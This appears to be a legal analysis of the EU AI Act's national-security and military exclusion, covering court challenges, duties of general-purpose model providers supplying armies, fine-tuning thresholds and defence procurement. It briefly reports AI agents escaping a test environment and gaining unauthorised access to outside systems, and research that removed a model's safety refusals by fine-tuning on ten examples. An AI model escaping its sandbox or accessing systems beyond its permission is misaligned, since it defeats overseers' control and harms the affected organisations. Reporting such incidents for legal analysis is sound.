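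The claimant's best precedent would be *Test-Achats* (2011). An EU directive barred insurers from charging men and women different premiums but let member states allow the practice indefinitely. The Court struck down that exception, reasoning that legislators may decide when to act but, once they do, must pursue their aim coherently. By analogy, a law meant to protect fundamental rights should not exempt some of the most intrusive users of AI.

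But the insurance exception allowed what the directive was meant to end, and no treaty article justified it. Parliament and the Council can justify Article 2(3) by the national security clause, even if the clause did not require such a wide exclusion. The Court also allows partial regulation. In 2008 it upheld an emissions trading law that covered steelmakers but not competing producers of aluminium and plastics, because the legislators had objective reasons for starting with a few industries.

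The 2014 judgment in *Digital Rights Ireland* would help a claimant less. According to a fact sheet from the Court of Justice of the EU on data protection cases, the Court annulled the EU's Data Retention Directive because it seriously infringed the rights to private life and data protection. That directive made companies keep everyone's phone and internet records, whereas Article 2(3) orders no surveillance. Under Article 51, the Charter also gives the EU no new powers or tasks, so a duty to regulate intelligence services would be hard to derive from it.

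The Court is therefore unlikely to declare the exclusion invalid. Doing so would also bring guided missiles under the AI Act, unless the Court could remove part of the paragraph and leave the rest workable.

### How narrowly must courts read it?

The Court prefers to interpret a law so that it stays valid. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), it upheld the EU directive on air passenger records, but only by interpreting it strictly, so that it rules out using self-learning AI to screen passengers before they travel. Vogiatzoglou expects the Court to interpret Article 2(3) of the AI Act strictly too, and the GDPR cases on penalty points and the Austrian parliament support her view.

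The Court can interpret "exclusively" and "national security" strictly, but it cannot ignore the words "regardless of the type of entity", so a contractor that runs a system for an intelligence service remains outside the Act. The Court could still hold that the exclusion does not cover a company acting on its own initiative. For example, the better reading is that a stadium operator must follow the Act if it scans visitors' faces for terrorists without any request from the state, even if it says its purpose is national security. National security is a responsibility of states, and the opening words of Article 2(3) refer to entities that member states have "entrusted" with such tasks. If the operator were exempt, any business that feared terrorism could opt out of the Act.

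The Court could not require such a mandate from sellers, because arms makers often develop products before any army orders them. The condition would make sense only for companies that use a system themselves.

The Court's definition limits the exclusion, though some critics assume it is as wide as a government wants. The Good Lobby, an advocacy group, warns that police with national security concerns can now use AI surveillance at political protests. Under the Court's definition, a concern alone is not enough, and police who ignored the ban on live face recognition because of one would risk a lawsuit.

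### Could Parliament and the Council amend it?

The treaties do not protect the present wording of Article 2(3). Parliament and the Council could change it if the Commission proposed an amendment. They rewrote other parts of the same article in July 2026, when they passed the Digital Omnibus under Article 114. The Council decides by qualified majority, so no single government has a veto, but four or more governments representing over 35% of the EU's population can block a proposal. The nine that asked for a national security reservation in 2021 represent about 40%.

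An amendment could follow the Cyber Resilience Act and apply the AI Act to ordinary commercial products, whoever buys them. It could also keep armies and intelligence services exempt as users but require their suppliers to test and document what they sell. Either change would have a good chance of surviving a government's challenge in court. Deleting the exclusion entirely would not have a good chance, because the Act would then cover weapons in use and intelligence services' secret systems.

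### How a case could reach the Court

Governments and EU institutions can ask the Court to annul a law, but only within about two months of its publication. That period ended in October 2024 for the AI Act and in October 2026 for the Digital Omnibus. Companies and citizens can almost never challenge legislation this way, because they must show that it concerns them individually.

The main remaining way to challenge Article 2(3) is through national courts. According to the CJEU, a national court can ask it about the interpretation of EU law or the validity of an EU act, and the answer binds other national courts facing a similar issue. Only the CJEU can declare an EU law invalid, so a national judge who doubted the validity of Article 2(3) would have to refer the question.

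A case is most likely to come from a supplier. If a regulator learned that a company was selling a banned system, such as one that infers religion from faces, it could fine the company up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The company would have good reason to argue in court that it sold the system only for national security. The judge would then have to decide what "exclusively" means, and could ask the Court to interpret it. A competitor that had paid to comply might also sue under national unfair competition law.

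An affected person would have a harder time, because anyone may complain to a market surveillance authority about a breach of the Act, but they must first learn that the system exists. Criminal trials offer a better chance, because the defence may discover that an intelligence service's software produced the first lead and ask whether police had been using it too. The defendant would need to show that the answer mattered to the trial.

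The Commission could sue a member state whose police used prohibited systems under a national security label, even if no victim had brought a case, much as it sued Poland over the declarations that judges had to make. Such a case would depend on evidence that the government controls, and the Commission would have to be willing to quarrel publicly with that government over security. The Court has not yet interpreted Article 2(3) by any of these routes.

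### Does the Charter apply to an excluded use?

The Charter always binds the EU's own institutions, including Parliament and the Council when they write an exclusion. It binds a member state only where another EU rule applies, as *Protectus* showed, and the AI Act imposes no obligation on an excluded use.

The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights does not cover an intelligence service's excluded software unless another EU rule applies to it. The Court's 2019 judgment in *TSN* supports this. EU law guarantees four weeks of paid leave, and Finnish collective agreements gave some workers more. The Court held that the Charter's right to paid leave did not cover the extra days, since EU law did not regulate them.

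The Charter does apply when a state relies on an exception to EU law. For example, a state that restricts imports of foreign software on security grounds must respect the Charter, because it is justifying a restriction on free movement. Article 2(3), by contrast, limits the Act's scope, so the state has no duty under the Act to depart from and nothing to justify.

Another EU rule will often apply at a later stage, as in the Hungarian immigration cases, and the Charter then protects the person whether or not the agency relied on AI. Matevžič explains that a judge's access to the secret file is not enough, because it does not let the person challenge the allegations. Without a later decision governed by another EU rule, a person whom the software marks for surveillance could not rely on the Charter.

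Vogiatzoglou goes further, arguing that EU data protection law and the Charter apply to a security service's AI whenever private companies, or public bodies such as the police, first collected the data. The Court has clearly held that they apply to what the companies themselves do, such as keeping the records and handing them over. It has not held that EU law also covers everything an agency later does with the data.

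### What the EU could still regulate

Internal market law gives the EU its widest reach over suppliers. The EU could use it to require testing, documentation and security for AI that companies sell to armies and intelligence services, and to restrict trade in particular systems. It gives the EU much less power over software that an intelligence service writes and keeps, and the EU could not use it to direct military operations. A member state could also invoke the armaments exception for some military products.

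Data protection law applies alongside the exclusion. In Osborne Clarke's marked-up version of the amended Act, Article 2(7) leaves the GDPR, the 2002 ePrivacy directive and the directive on police data unaffected, apart from two special provisions. Jurić (2024), in *Legal regulation on the use of artificial intelligence for national security purposes*, finds that the exceptions in the AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention cover both public and private entities, and therefore turns to data protection law.

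The EU could use its data protection power under Article 16 TFEU to write stricter rules for data brokers, telecoms operators and cloud companies that supply intelligence services. But Article 16 covers member states only when they act within the scope of EU law, so the EU could not use it to regulate interception by the services themselves. Data protection law also does not cover a program that recognises tanks.

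Vogiatzoglou thinks that systems processing only the data of people outside the EU also fall outside the rules. That is too broad, because the GDPR applies to companies established in the EU wherever the people in their data live. A German company that analysed Malian phone records for a commercial client would be covered.

Foreign policy decisions could apply directly to armies. In 2008 the Council adopted a common position that requires governments to assess arms exports against eight criteria, including respect for human rights in the destination country. It could adopt similar rules on exporting military AI, or on the systems that EU missions use. The treaty also requires the Council to set data protection rules for member states' foreign and security policy work, but the Council did not do so in the fifteen years after that provision took effect in 2009.

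Such decisions require unanimity, which makes them hard to adopt, and they could not govern domestic intelligence work. The Court has little power to enforce them, although in September 2024 it held that EU judges may review acts in this field that are not directly related to political or strategic choices. Two women had brought that case over the EU Kosovo mission's investigation of the killing and disappearance of their relatives.

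EU funding conditions can govern how a military system is designed, which the AI Act does not. The EU can require companies and research groups to adopt safeguards in return for funding, and can recover the money if they break the agreement. Vogiatzoglou notes that systems developed under EU security research programmes must comply with EU law despite the exclusion. But these conditions bind only those who accept them, and an army that pays for its own software does not have to accept them.

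## Whether general-purpose models escape the rules

A defence ministry that buys AI now often buys access to a general-purpose model that the provider also sells to banks, schools and other ministries. The AI Act regulates such a model separately from the systems built with it, and the main sentence of the exclusion in Article 2(3) covers only systems. The provider therefore usually keeps its duties when an army becomes a customer, but those duties have little effect on how the army uses the model.

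### A word missing from Article 2(3)

Training a general-purpose model on large amounts of text, images or other data produces a file of numbers, called weights. The model becomes part of a system when someone adds a chat window, a link to a document store or instructions for a particular task. For example, an assistant that answers civil servants' questions using Mistral Medium, a model from the French company Mistral AI, is a system. One company can provide the model and another the system, each with its own duties.

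The provider of an AI system has duties under the AI Act once it sells the system or puts it into service. The Act uses the term "putting into service" only for systems, so the provider of a general-purpose model has duties only after it places the model on the market by supplying it commercially.

In Osborne Clarke's marked-up version of the amended Act, the Article 2 exclusion for military, defence and national security uses mentions only "AI systems", while the article's paragraphs on scientific research and development before release mention "AI systems or AI models". Lawyers normally treat such a difference as deliberate, but this one may be an oversight. The governments wrote the exclusion in 2021 and 2022, before the Act had a chapter on general-purpose models, and the negotiators who added that chapter may have updated the research paragraphs but overlooked the military one. However,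 legislators amended both Article 2 and the chapter on models in July 2026 without adding "models" to the exclusion.

The opening sentence of Article 2(3) is broader in one respect, because it limits the whole regulation, including the chapter on models. But it covers only areas outside EU law and the member states' competences on national security. A company that sells a model to an army could invoke it, though the argument might not succeed.

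### What model providers have to do

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. They do not discuss the military exclusion. Under their rule of thumb, a model is general-purpose if training it took more than 10²³ operations (single calculations, such as one multiplication) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that does only one kind of task does not qualify, however large it is. The obligations for general-purpose models therefore do not apply to software that only recognises vehicles in satellite pictures, whoever buys it.

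The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most capable models. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass this threshold. It can argue that the model is less capable than expected for that amount of computation, but the Commission does not accept safeguards as grounds for avoiding the classification.

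| Duty | Ordinary model | Free and open-source model without systemic risk | Model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build systems on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| A policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A public summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An EU representative, if the provider is based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
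| Evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

A provider that put its model on the market before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, turns these duties into specific commitments in chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, and Mistral signed while Meta refused. The Commission checks signatories mainly against the code. Other providers must show by other means that they comply, and can expect more questions.

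The Commission alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models, through its AI Office. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, test models, request changes or a recall, and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For these tests, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission ask for source code, weights and access to the servers that run the model, and require the provider to switch off logs that would record the Commission's inspection. In urgent cases the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings.

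The EU AI Office has few people to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the enforcement powers took effect. The policy group Pour Demain recommended that at least 160 people supervise these models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

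The AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with extra questions for those with systemic-risk models, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, who represents model providers. In October the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told a summit in Dublin that the office had asked about security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, links the requests to two incidents in which an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked the platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents, so the Commission's authority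 over models is uncertain even when no military customer is involved.

### A public model under an ordinary contract

The best-documented European example is France's work with Mistral. In March 2025 the French Ministry of the Armed Forces announced that AMIAD, its agency for defence AI, had signed a memorandum with Mistral aimed at a strategic partnership. A three-year framework agreement took effect in December, according to Army Recognition's *France deploys Mistral AI across military to accelerate operational decision making*, which cites the ministry. The agreement lets the armed forces and affiliated bodies use Mistral's models, software and services. The Star's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (2026), a Reuters report, lists the Atomic Energy Commission, the national aerospace research office and the navy's hydrographic service among those bodies.

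Civilian parts of the French state also use Mistral. The French Ministry of the Economy's *Convention de délégation de gestion* (2025) is an agreement with the state's digital directorate to trial Mistral Medium across ministries. Luxembourg's defence minister was among those who signed a general partnership with Mistral in June 2025, according to the Government of Luxembourg's *Mistral AI and Luxembourg enter into a strategic partnership* (2025). A separate contract covers Luxembourg's armed forces, according to Mistral AI's *Government of Luxembourg integrates AI solutions across government operations* (2026).

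When a ministry buys a publicly available model under an ordinary contract, the developer keeps all its duties for that model. The developer placed the model on the market when it first offered it in the EU, and a later sale to a ministry does not change that. It must still document the model, respect copyright, publish a summary of the training content and, if the model poses systemic risk, evaluate it. If the developer also sells civilians an assistant built on the model, it has a system provider's duties too, such as making sure that users know they are talking to a machine.

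The ministry has no duties under the Act when it uses the assistant for defence. Some users under the French agreement may also have civilian purposes. The hydrographic service, for example, makes charts for merchant ships as well as the navy. If it used an assistant to answer merchant captains' questions, that use would fall under the Act.

The duty to report serious incidents is the hardest to apply. Providers of systemic-risk models must report such incidents to the AI Office, including deaths that their models indirectly caused, and there is no exception for military customers. Suppose officers use an assistant built on such a model to summarise reports before an artillery strike, and it confuses a school with a depot. The provider may never hear about the strike, or its contract may forbid it to pass the information on. The EU treaties also let a member state withhold information when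 it considers that disclosure would harm its essential security interests. The AI Office would therefore probably receive no report, although the duty still applies.

A ministry can also build its own assistant. Since early 2025, all civilian and military staff of the French Ministry of the Armed Forces have had a generative AI platform, GenIAl.intradef, to help with everyday work, according to the ministry's *Le ministère des Armées se dote d'une plateforme d'IA générative multiservices* (2025). The ministry is the provider of that system, while whoever put the underlying model on the market remains responsible for the duties that apply to the model. It is doubtful whether everyday office work counts as a defence purpose, but the answer changes few of the duties that apply to a general office assistant.

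### An open-weight model that an army downloads

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download a model and run it without a contract. An army can do this without telling the developer. The developer's duties begin when it first uploads the model for the EU market and stay the same whoever downloads it.

Developers of free and open-source models that pose no systemic risk are exempt from all duties except having a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training data. To qualify, they must also publish the model's weights, architecture and instructions for use, and charge nothing for access. Developers of models above the systemic-risk threshold have the full set of duties.

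The conditions for the open-source exemption make it harder for a developer to bar military use. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, the licence must generally permit any use. Developers may add safety terms against uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, as long as the terms are proportionate and do not unfairly target a category of users. A ban on building weapons that fire without a human decision might pass this test. A ban on all armed forces probably would not, because it would also block harmless uses, such as a military hospital translating its letters. The developer could still include such a ban, but it would then have to produce the documentation that the exemption waives.

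An army that builds a system on a downloaded model is both the system's provider and its deployer, and it has no duties under the Act as long as the purpose is only military. One rule in the Commission's guidelines seems to conflict with this. If a foreign developer has clearly ruled out use of its model in the EU, the Commission treats whoever builds the model into a system and puts that system into service there as the model's provider. Applied literally, the rule would make the army responsible for the model's copyright policy and training summary. The army has a good argument that the rule does not apply, because it supplies nothing in the course of a commercial activity and so does not place a model on the market as the Act defines it. The rule also applies only when a system is put into service, and the Act does not cover the army's system.

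### A model that a contractor fine-tunes

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset, for example to teach it military abbreviations. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes this as exceptional.

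Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, five times the systemic-risk threshold, and a defence contractor then fine-tunes it with 10²⁴ operations.

- A third of 5 × 10²⁵ is about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations.
- The contractor used 10²⁴, which is 2% of the original compute.
- It would have to use almost 17 times as much to become a provider.

The contractor therefore has no duties for the model. The original developer keeps its duties for the original model, including assessing systemic risk. If the contractor sells its system only for defence, the system falls outside the Act, so nobody has to document the military version for a regulator.

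Developers often keep their training compute secret. If a contractor cannot estimate it, the guidelines use a third of the relevant threshold instead. For a systemic-risk model, the threshold is 10²⁵, so the substitute figure is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. The contractor in the example is still below it, but a larger project's status could depend on what the contractor knows about the original model's training compute.

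| Original model | Fine-tuning | Limit | Does the contractor become a provider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁵, known | 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | No |
| 5 × 10²⁵, unknown | 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | No |
| 5 × 10²⁵, known | 5 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | No |
| 5 × 10²⁵, unknown | 5 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Yes, with the systemic-risk duties |
| 2 × 10²⁴, known | 10²⁴ | 6.7 × 10²³ | Yes, without the systemic-risk duties |

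A contractor that exceeds the limit and ends up with a general-purpose model must document only its modification and the data it used.

Compute is a poor guide to how much fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues overrode the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten examples. A contractor that removed a model's refusals in this way for a military customer would use far less than a third of the original compute. The Commission concedes in the guidelines that compute is an imperfect proxy and that few modifications may currently reach the limit, but it chose the measure because companies can calculate it easily.

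The result also depends on who does the fine-tuning. In Inside Telecom's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement*, Mistral says France will run its models on French infrastructure, with versions fine-tuned on defence data. Under the guidelines, anything the original developer does to its model after the main training run, or has done on its behalf, counts as part of the same model's lifecycle. Mistral's documentation therefore has to cover the military version if Mistral does the fine-tuning, but not if the ministry or an independent contractor does the same work. The Commission distinguishes these cases by factors such as who controls the weights.

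The developer's own fine-tuning can also count towards the systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ operations. If the developer used 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations to train the original model and 10²⁴ to fine-tune the defence version, the total is 1.05 × 10²⁵, slightly above the threshold. A ministry that wants to keep its version outside the AI Office's oversight therefore has a reason to obtain the weights and do the fine-tuning itself.

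### A model made for one ministry

No published account of the French agreement describes a model that Mistral trained from scratch for the armed forces alone, but such a model may follow. Mistral AI's *Through AMIAD, the French Ministry of Defense is advancing research with Mistral* (2026) lists joint research on multimodal models, robotics and embedded systems, as well as product development for French defence. If a company trained a large general-purpose model for a ministry and sold it to nobody else, the Act could support either of two results.

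On a literal reading, the company has all the model duties. The exclusion covers only systems, and the Act defines a general-purpose model by its abilities, "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market". Delivery to one paying customer is still a commercial supply, and the guidelines list copying a model onto a customer's own infrastructure as one way of placing it on the market. The company would have to publish a summary of the training content and, if training used more than 10²⁵ operations, notify the Commission. The AI Office could ask for the weights. This reading fits the Court's usual strict interpretation of security exclusions. There is also a safety argument for it, because thieves could misuse a powerful model no matter who had ordered it.

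On a purposive reading, the company has no duties. The opening sentence of Article 2(3) protects the states' competences on national security even when a company does the work, and a state uses that competence when it orders a secret model for its intelligence service. The reasons in recital 24 for excluding such systems apply equally to the model inside them. It would be strange to exempt an intelligence service's software but make the supplier publish a description of the model's training data, which could show an adversary what interests the service. This argument is weaker for an army's model, because the opening sentence mentions national security but not defence.

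The wording favours the literal reading, but the duties to publish information would be hard to reconcile with the treaty's national security clause. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and to protect trade secrets in doing so, but it does not mention state secrets there. A court could apply the chapter on general-purpose models but set aside the duties that would expose security work. Requiring confidential documentation for the AI Office would be easier to defend than requiring a public summary, though a ministry might object to both.

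The contract might also determine whether the rules apply, without any need for Article 2(3). A provider is someone who develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name. If the ministry commissions, owns and keeps the model, it could argue that it had the model developed but never placed it on the market. The guidelines cover a customer that commissions a model and then markets it, but not one that keeps it. The argument would fail if the developer kept the right to sell the model to others.

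### A model built inside an intelligence service

An intelligence service that trains its own model and uses it on its own computers has no duties under the Act. The service does not sell the model, so the model never reaches the market and has no provider in the legal sense. The Act also excludes the system the service builds around the model, because the system's purpose is national security.

One example in the Commission's guidelines suggests that the Act could cover a model that an intelligence service develops and uses for surveillance. It counts a model as placed on the market when its developer uses it for internal processes that "affect the rights of natural persons in the Union", as surveillance plainly does. But the Act's definition requires a commercial activity, and non-binding guidelines cannot remove that condition. The opening sentence of Article 2(3) would protect the service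 in any case.

The same example matters more for private companies. A firm might train a model, never share it, and use it to write analyses for an intelligence service. The guidelines treat a model used internally as placed on the market when that use is essential for providing a service to third parties. On the literal reading, the Act would therefore cover the firm's model, even though it would exclude the firm's system for being used only for national security.

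If the intelligence service later gave its model to the police, any system the police built on it would have to comply with the Act. The police would have trouble complying, because no model provider would have a duty to give them documentation.

### What the model duties leave out

Suppose an intelligence service uses a public model to read intercepted messages and list people who may be planning violence. The model mistakes a joke in dialect for a threat, and officers put the writer under surveillance. The developer may have met every duty in the table by documenting the model, publishing the summary and testing whether the model could help someone build a weapon. But no rule required anyone to check how accurately the model interprets that dialect for a use that affects people's freedom.

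The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists hacking, the manipulation of people, violations of fundamental rights, AI that escapes human control, and incidents with nuclear, radiological, chemical or biological material among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address. Most of these risks could arise whoever uses the model. The Act also defines systemic risk by harm that can spread at scale through the companies and products that depend on a model, so an intelligence service's mistaken list of suspects would rarely qualify.

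The exclusion removes the duties for high-risk systems that would help the person on the list, such as human oversight, logs and tested accuracy. The AI Office cannot make up for this, because its powers apply to model providers and not to the organisations that use the models, as Lawfare explains. The Office could ask a developer how it monitors its customers, but the developer may have nothing to report when the weights are on a ministry's own servers.

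Armies still benefit from some of the duties on model developers. When a defence ministry buys a systemic-risk model, the developer has had to test it for dangerous capabilities and protect it against theft. Developers must also give information about their models to companies that build on them. It is unclear whether a ministry has a right to this information, because the Act does not apply to the system it is building, but it can ask for the documents in its contract.

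### Suppliers' own terms

Many developers limit by contract what customers may do with their models. The AI Act requires a model's technical documentation to include any acceptable use policy but does not specify what the policy must forbid, so a developer can ban military use, allow it with conditions or allow all uses.

A supplier's terms can matter a great deal, because for uses the AI Act excludes they may be the only written limits designed specifically for AI. The Pentagon pressed Anthropic to remove safeguards that stopped its models from being used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and Besliu reported in March 2026 that the company had resisted. Nothing in the AI Act would prevent a European ministry from making the same demand.

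A serious objection to relying on suppliers' own limits is that elected governments answer to parliaments and courts for how they defend a country, whereas a company answers mainly to its owners. A ministry also cannot plan an operation around software that a supplier might withdraw halfway through. However, the developer usually knows best where its model fails, and a refusal to let an unreliable model choose targets is partly a technical judgement. The objection would be stronger if a law already limited these uses, because a supplier's refusal would then replace a public decision, but without such a law the refusal may be the only check on them.

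Contract terms are also hard to enforce once a customer has the weights. In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army had built a military tool on Meta's Llama, although Meta's terms forbade military use. Mistral is a willing supplier to the French ministry, but the ministry has similar freedom in practice because it runs the models on its own infrastructure. This makes France less dependent on Mistral, and the company loses much of its ability to see or stop uses it dislikes.

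The AI Act could affect a dispute like Anthropic's in one situation, where a government asks the provider of a systemic-risk model for a version without a safeguard that the provider relies on to reduce a systemic risk. The provider would remain responsible for that version, because the guidelines treat a version that the provider makes itself as the same model. If a ministry asked for a version that will write software for breaking into computer networks, the provider would have to assess the risk of cyber offence again and protect the weights accordingly. The ministry's decision to use such software would remain outside the Act.

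### Civilian rules and military supply

Civilian AI regulation still affects military buyers despite the exclusion. In *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense*, a paper for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, Cheverton (2025) argues that defence exemptions give incomplete protection when a technology has both civilian and military users. Rules on general-purpose AI can change which products exist, what they cost and how courts interpret neighbouring laws. Limits on police AI can also raise prices for armies, because suppliers have fewer customers to share their costs. She advises defence ministries to take part in debates about civilian rules, and to adopt civilian technical standards and safety tools where they can.

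PrimerAI, which sponsored the paper, sells AI software to defence and intelligence customers and has an obvious interest in lighter rules. Cheverton also describes regulation's possible effects without measuring its actual ones. Still, it is easy to see how the EU's model rules could work the way she describes. A copyright policy affects what a developer puts into its training data, and every customer, including the army, gets the resulting model. A developer that finds the EU's duties too heavy may release its model there late or not at all, which also limits the choice for ministries.

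If the Commission used its new power to keep a model off the market, a ministry that uses the model over the internet could lose access along with everyone else. A ministry that already has the weights on its own servers could keep using the model, at least until it needed an update. Whether the developer could continue to supply only the ministry would depend on the interpretation of Article 2(3), which is unsettled. On the literal reading, a delivery to the ministry is an ordinary supply on the EU market, so the Commission's order would stop it. On the purposive reading, the state could ask the developer to continue.

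Cheverton also warns about public registers of AI models. She accepts that a register could easily leave out models built specifically for defence, but thinks an entry for the commercial or open-source model underneath a military tool could help an adversary. The EU's list of systemic-risk models poses little such danger as long as it contains only models that anyone can buy, because an entry does not reveal which customers are armies. Mistral and the French ministry have in any case announced their agreement themselves.

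## Defence purchasing and EU defence money

When a defence ministry buys an AI system only for military use, the AI Act imposes no duties on the ministry, and none on the seller if it offers the system for no other use. EU procurement law still limits how the ministry may choose its supplier, and the EU attaches conditions to the money it gives companies to develop military technology.

### How a ministry has to buy

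The defence procurement directive (2009/81/EC) makes ministries open their larger defence contracts to competition from companies in other member states. It covers military equipment, equipment that involves classified information, and related services and building works. The ministry normally publishes a notice, invites qualified companies to bid and may negotiate with them. It can require bidders to protect classified information and guarantee deliveries in a crisis. It can also reject a company that it considers a security risk, including on evidence from secret sources. According to the CJEU's summary of his September 2026 opinion on excluded bidders, Advocate General Biondi says that a buyer need not mention a security ground for exclusion in the tender documents if the ground follows from a general law that a careful bidder would know.

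Some contracts fall outside the directive, so a state needs no tender for intelligence activities, for purchases from another government, or for a new product that it develops jointly with another member state. An intelligence service can therefore choose any company to supply software for sorting intercepted messages. Ordinary office purchases come under the general procurement directive of 2014. In its September 2026 announcement *Commission proposes simpler and more strategic public procurement rules*, the European Commission proposed to replace the general rules with a single regulation and to cut the number of procedures from five to three.

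Like the AI Act, the defence procurement directive is internal market law. Meershoek (2022) argues that this is the wrong legal basis, because the directive was meant to help build the military capabilities that the EU's security and defence policy needs, and those capabilities belong to the member states. The same argument would apply to any future AI law for military suppliers. The Court has not had to rule on the argument, and Parliament and the Council amended the directive in 2026, again under the internal market articles.

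### The armaments exception

Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets a member state take "such measures as it considers necessary" to protect essential security interests connected with the production of or trade in arms, munitions and war material. In 1958 the Council listed the products this covers. A ministry that can rely on this exception may buy from one company without publishing anything. The article also lets member states withhold sensitive information.

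The words "as it considers necessary" suggest that the ministry's own opinion settles the matter. The Court has not accepted this. A ministry that skips a tender has to be able to show that:

1. the product is of a type on the 1958 list;
2. the product is military by its own characteristics, and the ministry wants it for a military purpose;
3. an essential security interest is at stake, not just jobs or a national industry;
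4. a tender could not have protected that interest.

For years Italy bought helicopters for several military and civilian corps directly from Agusta, a company in which the state held a share, without ever holding a tender. The European Court of Justice ruled against Italy, and its press release, *Italy is declared to be in breach of its Treaty obligations* (2008), reports that Italy itself described the helicopters as certainly for civilian use and only possibly for military use. The Court held that a state must follow the procurement rules when it buys equipment whose military use is "hardly certain", and also when it buys helicopters for a military corps to use for civilian purposes. It rejected Italy's other arguments because Italy had not proved that a tender would reveal sensitive information, or that only Agusta could supply helicopters compatible with the existing fleet.

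The Finnish case, *InsTiimi*, concerned equipment that the buyer definitely wanted for military use. Without publishing a notice, the Finnish Defence Forces asked four companies to bid for a tiltable turntable, a platform that holds and turns objects during electromagnetic measurements. InsTiimi, one of the four, complained. The headnote in the CJEU's *Insinööritoimisto InsTiimi Oy* (2012) describes the product as having a largely similar civilian application. The Court held that the buyer's military purpose was not enough for the exception to apply. The turntable's intrinsic characteristics also had to show that it had been specially designed and developed for military purposes, which could include substantial modification of a civilian product. The Court left the Finnish court to decide whether they did.

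*Defence Procurement*, a case note on the judgment, says the key condition is a specifically military purpose, which is hard to determine for products with mixed uses. The Court at least told national judges to examine the product instead of taking the buyer's word.

The 2018 Austrian case shows how much a state must prove about the tender itself. As the Commission explained in *Commission refers Austria to Court of Justice over the direct award*, Austrian law required federal authorities to have passports, identity cards and driving licences printed by the former state printing office, which was by then a private company. Passports are not arms, so Austria relied on the rule about secret information and on the security exemptions in the procurement directives. It argued that it needed a guaranteed supply and one trusted printer under close official supervision.

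In *Commission v Austria*, the Court largely followed the strict approach that Advocate General Kokott (2017) had proposed. Sanchez-Graells, in *Why call it essential national interest when you mean control?*, quotes the central passage, which requires a state to establish that its interests "could not have been attained within a competitive tendering procedure". Austria could have run a tender for a single printer, written inspections and secrecy duties into the contract, and screened the bidders. On Sanchez-Graells's reading, the Court gave little weight to Austria's special relationship with the printer because a contract could have recreated it with another company.

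The exception also protects competition in civilian goods. Italy subsidised two military projects at AgustaWestland, the A139 helicopter and the BA609 tilt-rotor, which also benefited civilian versions. HeliHub's *AgustaWestland to pay back Eu25 million in EU subsidies* (2011) reports that the company had to repay part of the support. A developer that received government money for a military language model could also have to repay some of it if it then sold a version to banks. In *Case C‑387/05* (2009), the European Court of Justice rejected Italy's argument that it could import military equipment duty-free because customs duties made defence more expensive. The Court thought the argument even weaker for goods with both civilian and military uses.

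National courts can be more generous to governments than the EU Court of Justice in Luxembourg. In 2024 the Belgian government awarded a 20-year partnership with the arms maker FN Herstal, worth €1,463,187,000 including tax, under Article 346. Its budget inspectors had advised against the deal, according to TenderWolf. The German manufacturer Heckler & Koch sued, arguing that the partnership covered activities that were not strictly military and served industrial interests, and that 20 years was disproportionate. Loyens & Loeff's *Belgian State Council confirms wide discretion under Article 346 TFEU* describes a ruling that left the government much freedom. The products were on the 1958 list, which made the case easier than one about software. Still, the strict cases in Luxembourg were mostly brought by the Commission, which has to decide that a dispute with a government is worth pursuing,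 and most purchases never get that far. Meershoek notes that member states still use the exception extensively.

### Targeting software and a language model

The 1958 list predates the sale of software packages to armies, but it includes military fire control equipment, such as firing computers, and military electronic equipment. Under the directive's preamble, the list should be read broadly as technology changes, and civilian products later adapted for use as arms also count. A program that finds artillery in drone video and sends the coordinates to a gun battery should therefore qualify as war material. It is designed to direct fire and has no civilian market.

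A public language model is more like the Finnish turntable. An army may use it to summarise intelligence reports, and a law firm may use the identical model to summarise contracts. The army's purpose does not change the product's characteristics, so the armaments exception should not apply. If the work involves classified documents, the army can use the defence directive, which includes protections for secrets. Otherwise the general purchasing rules apply.

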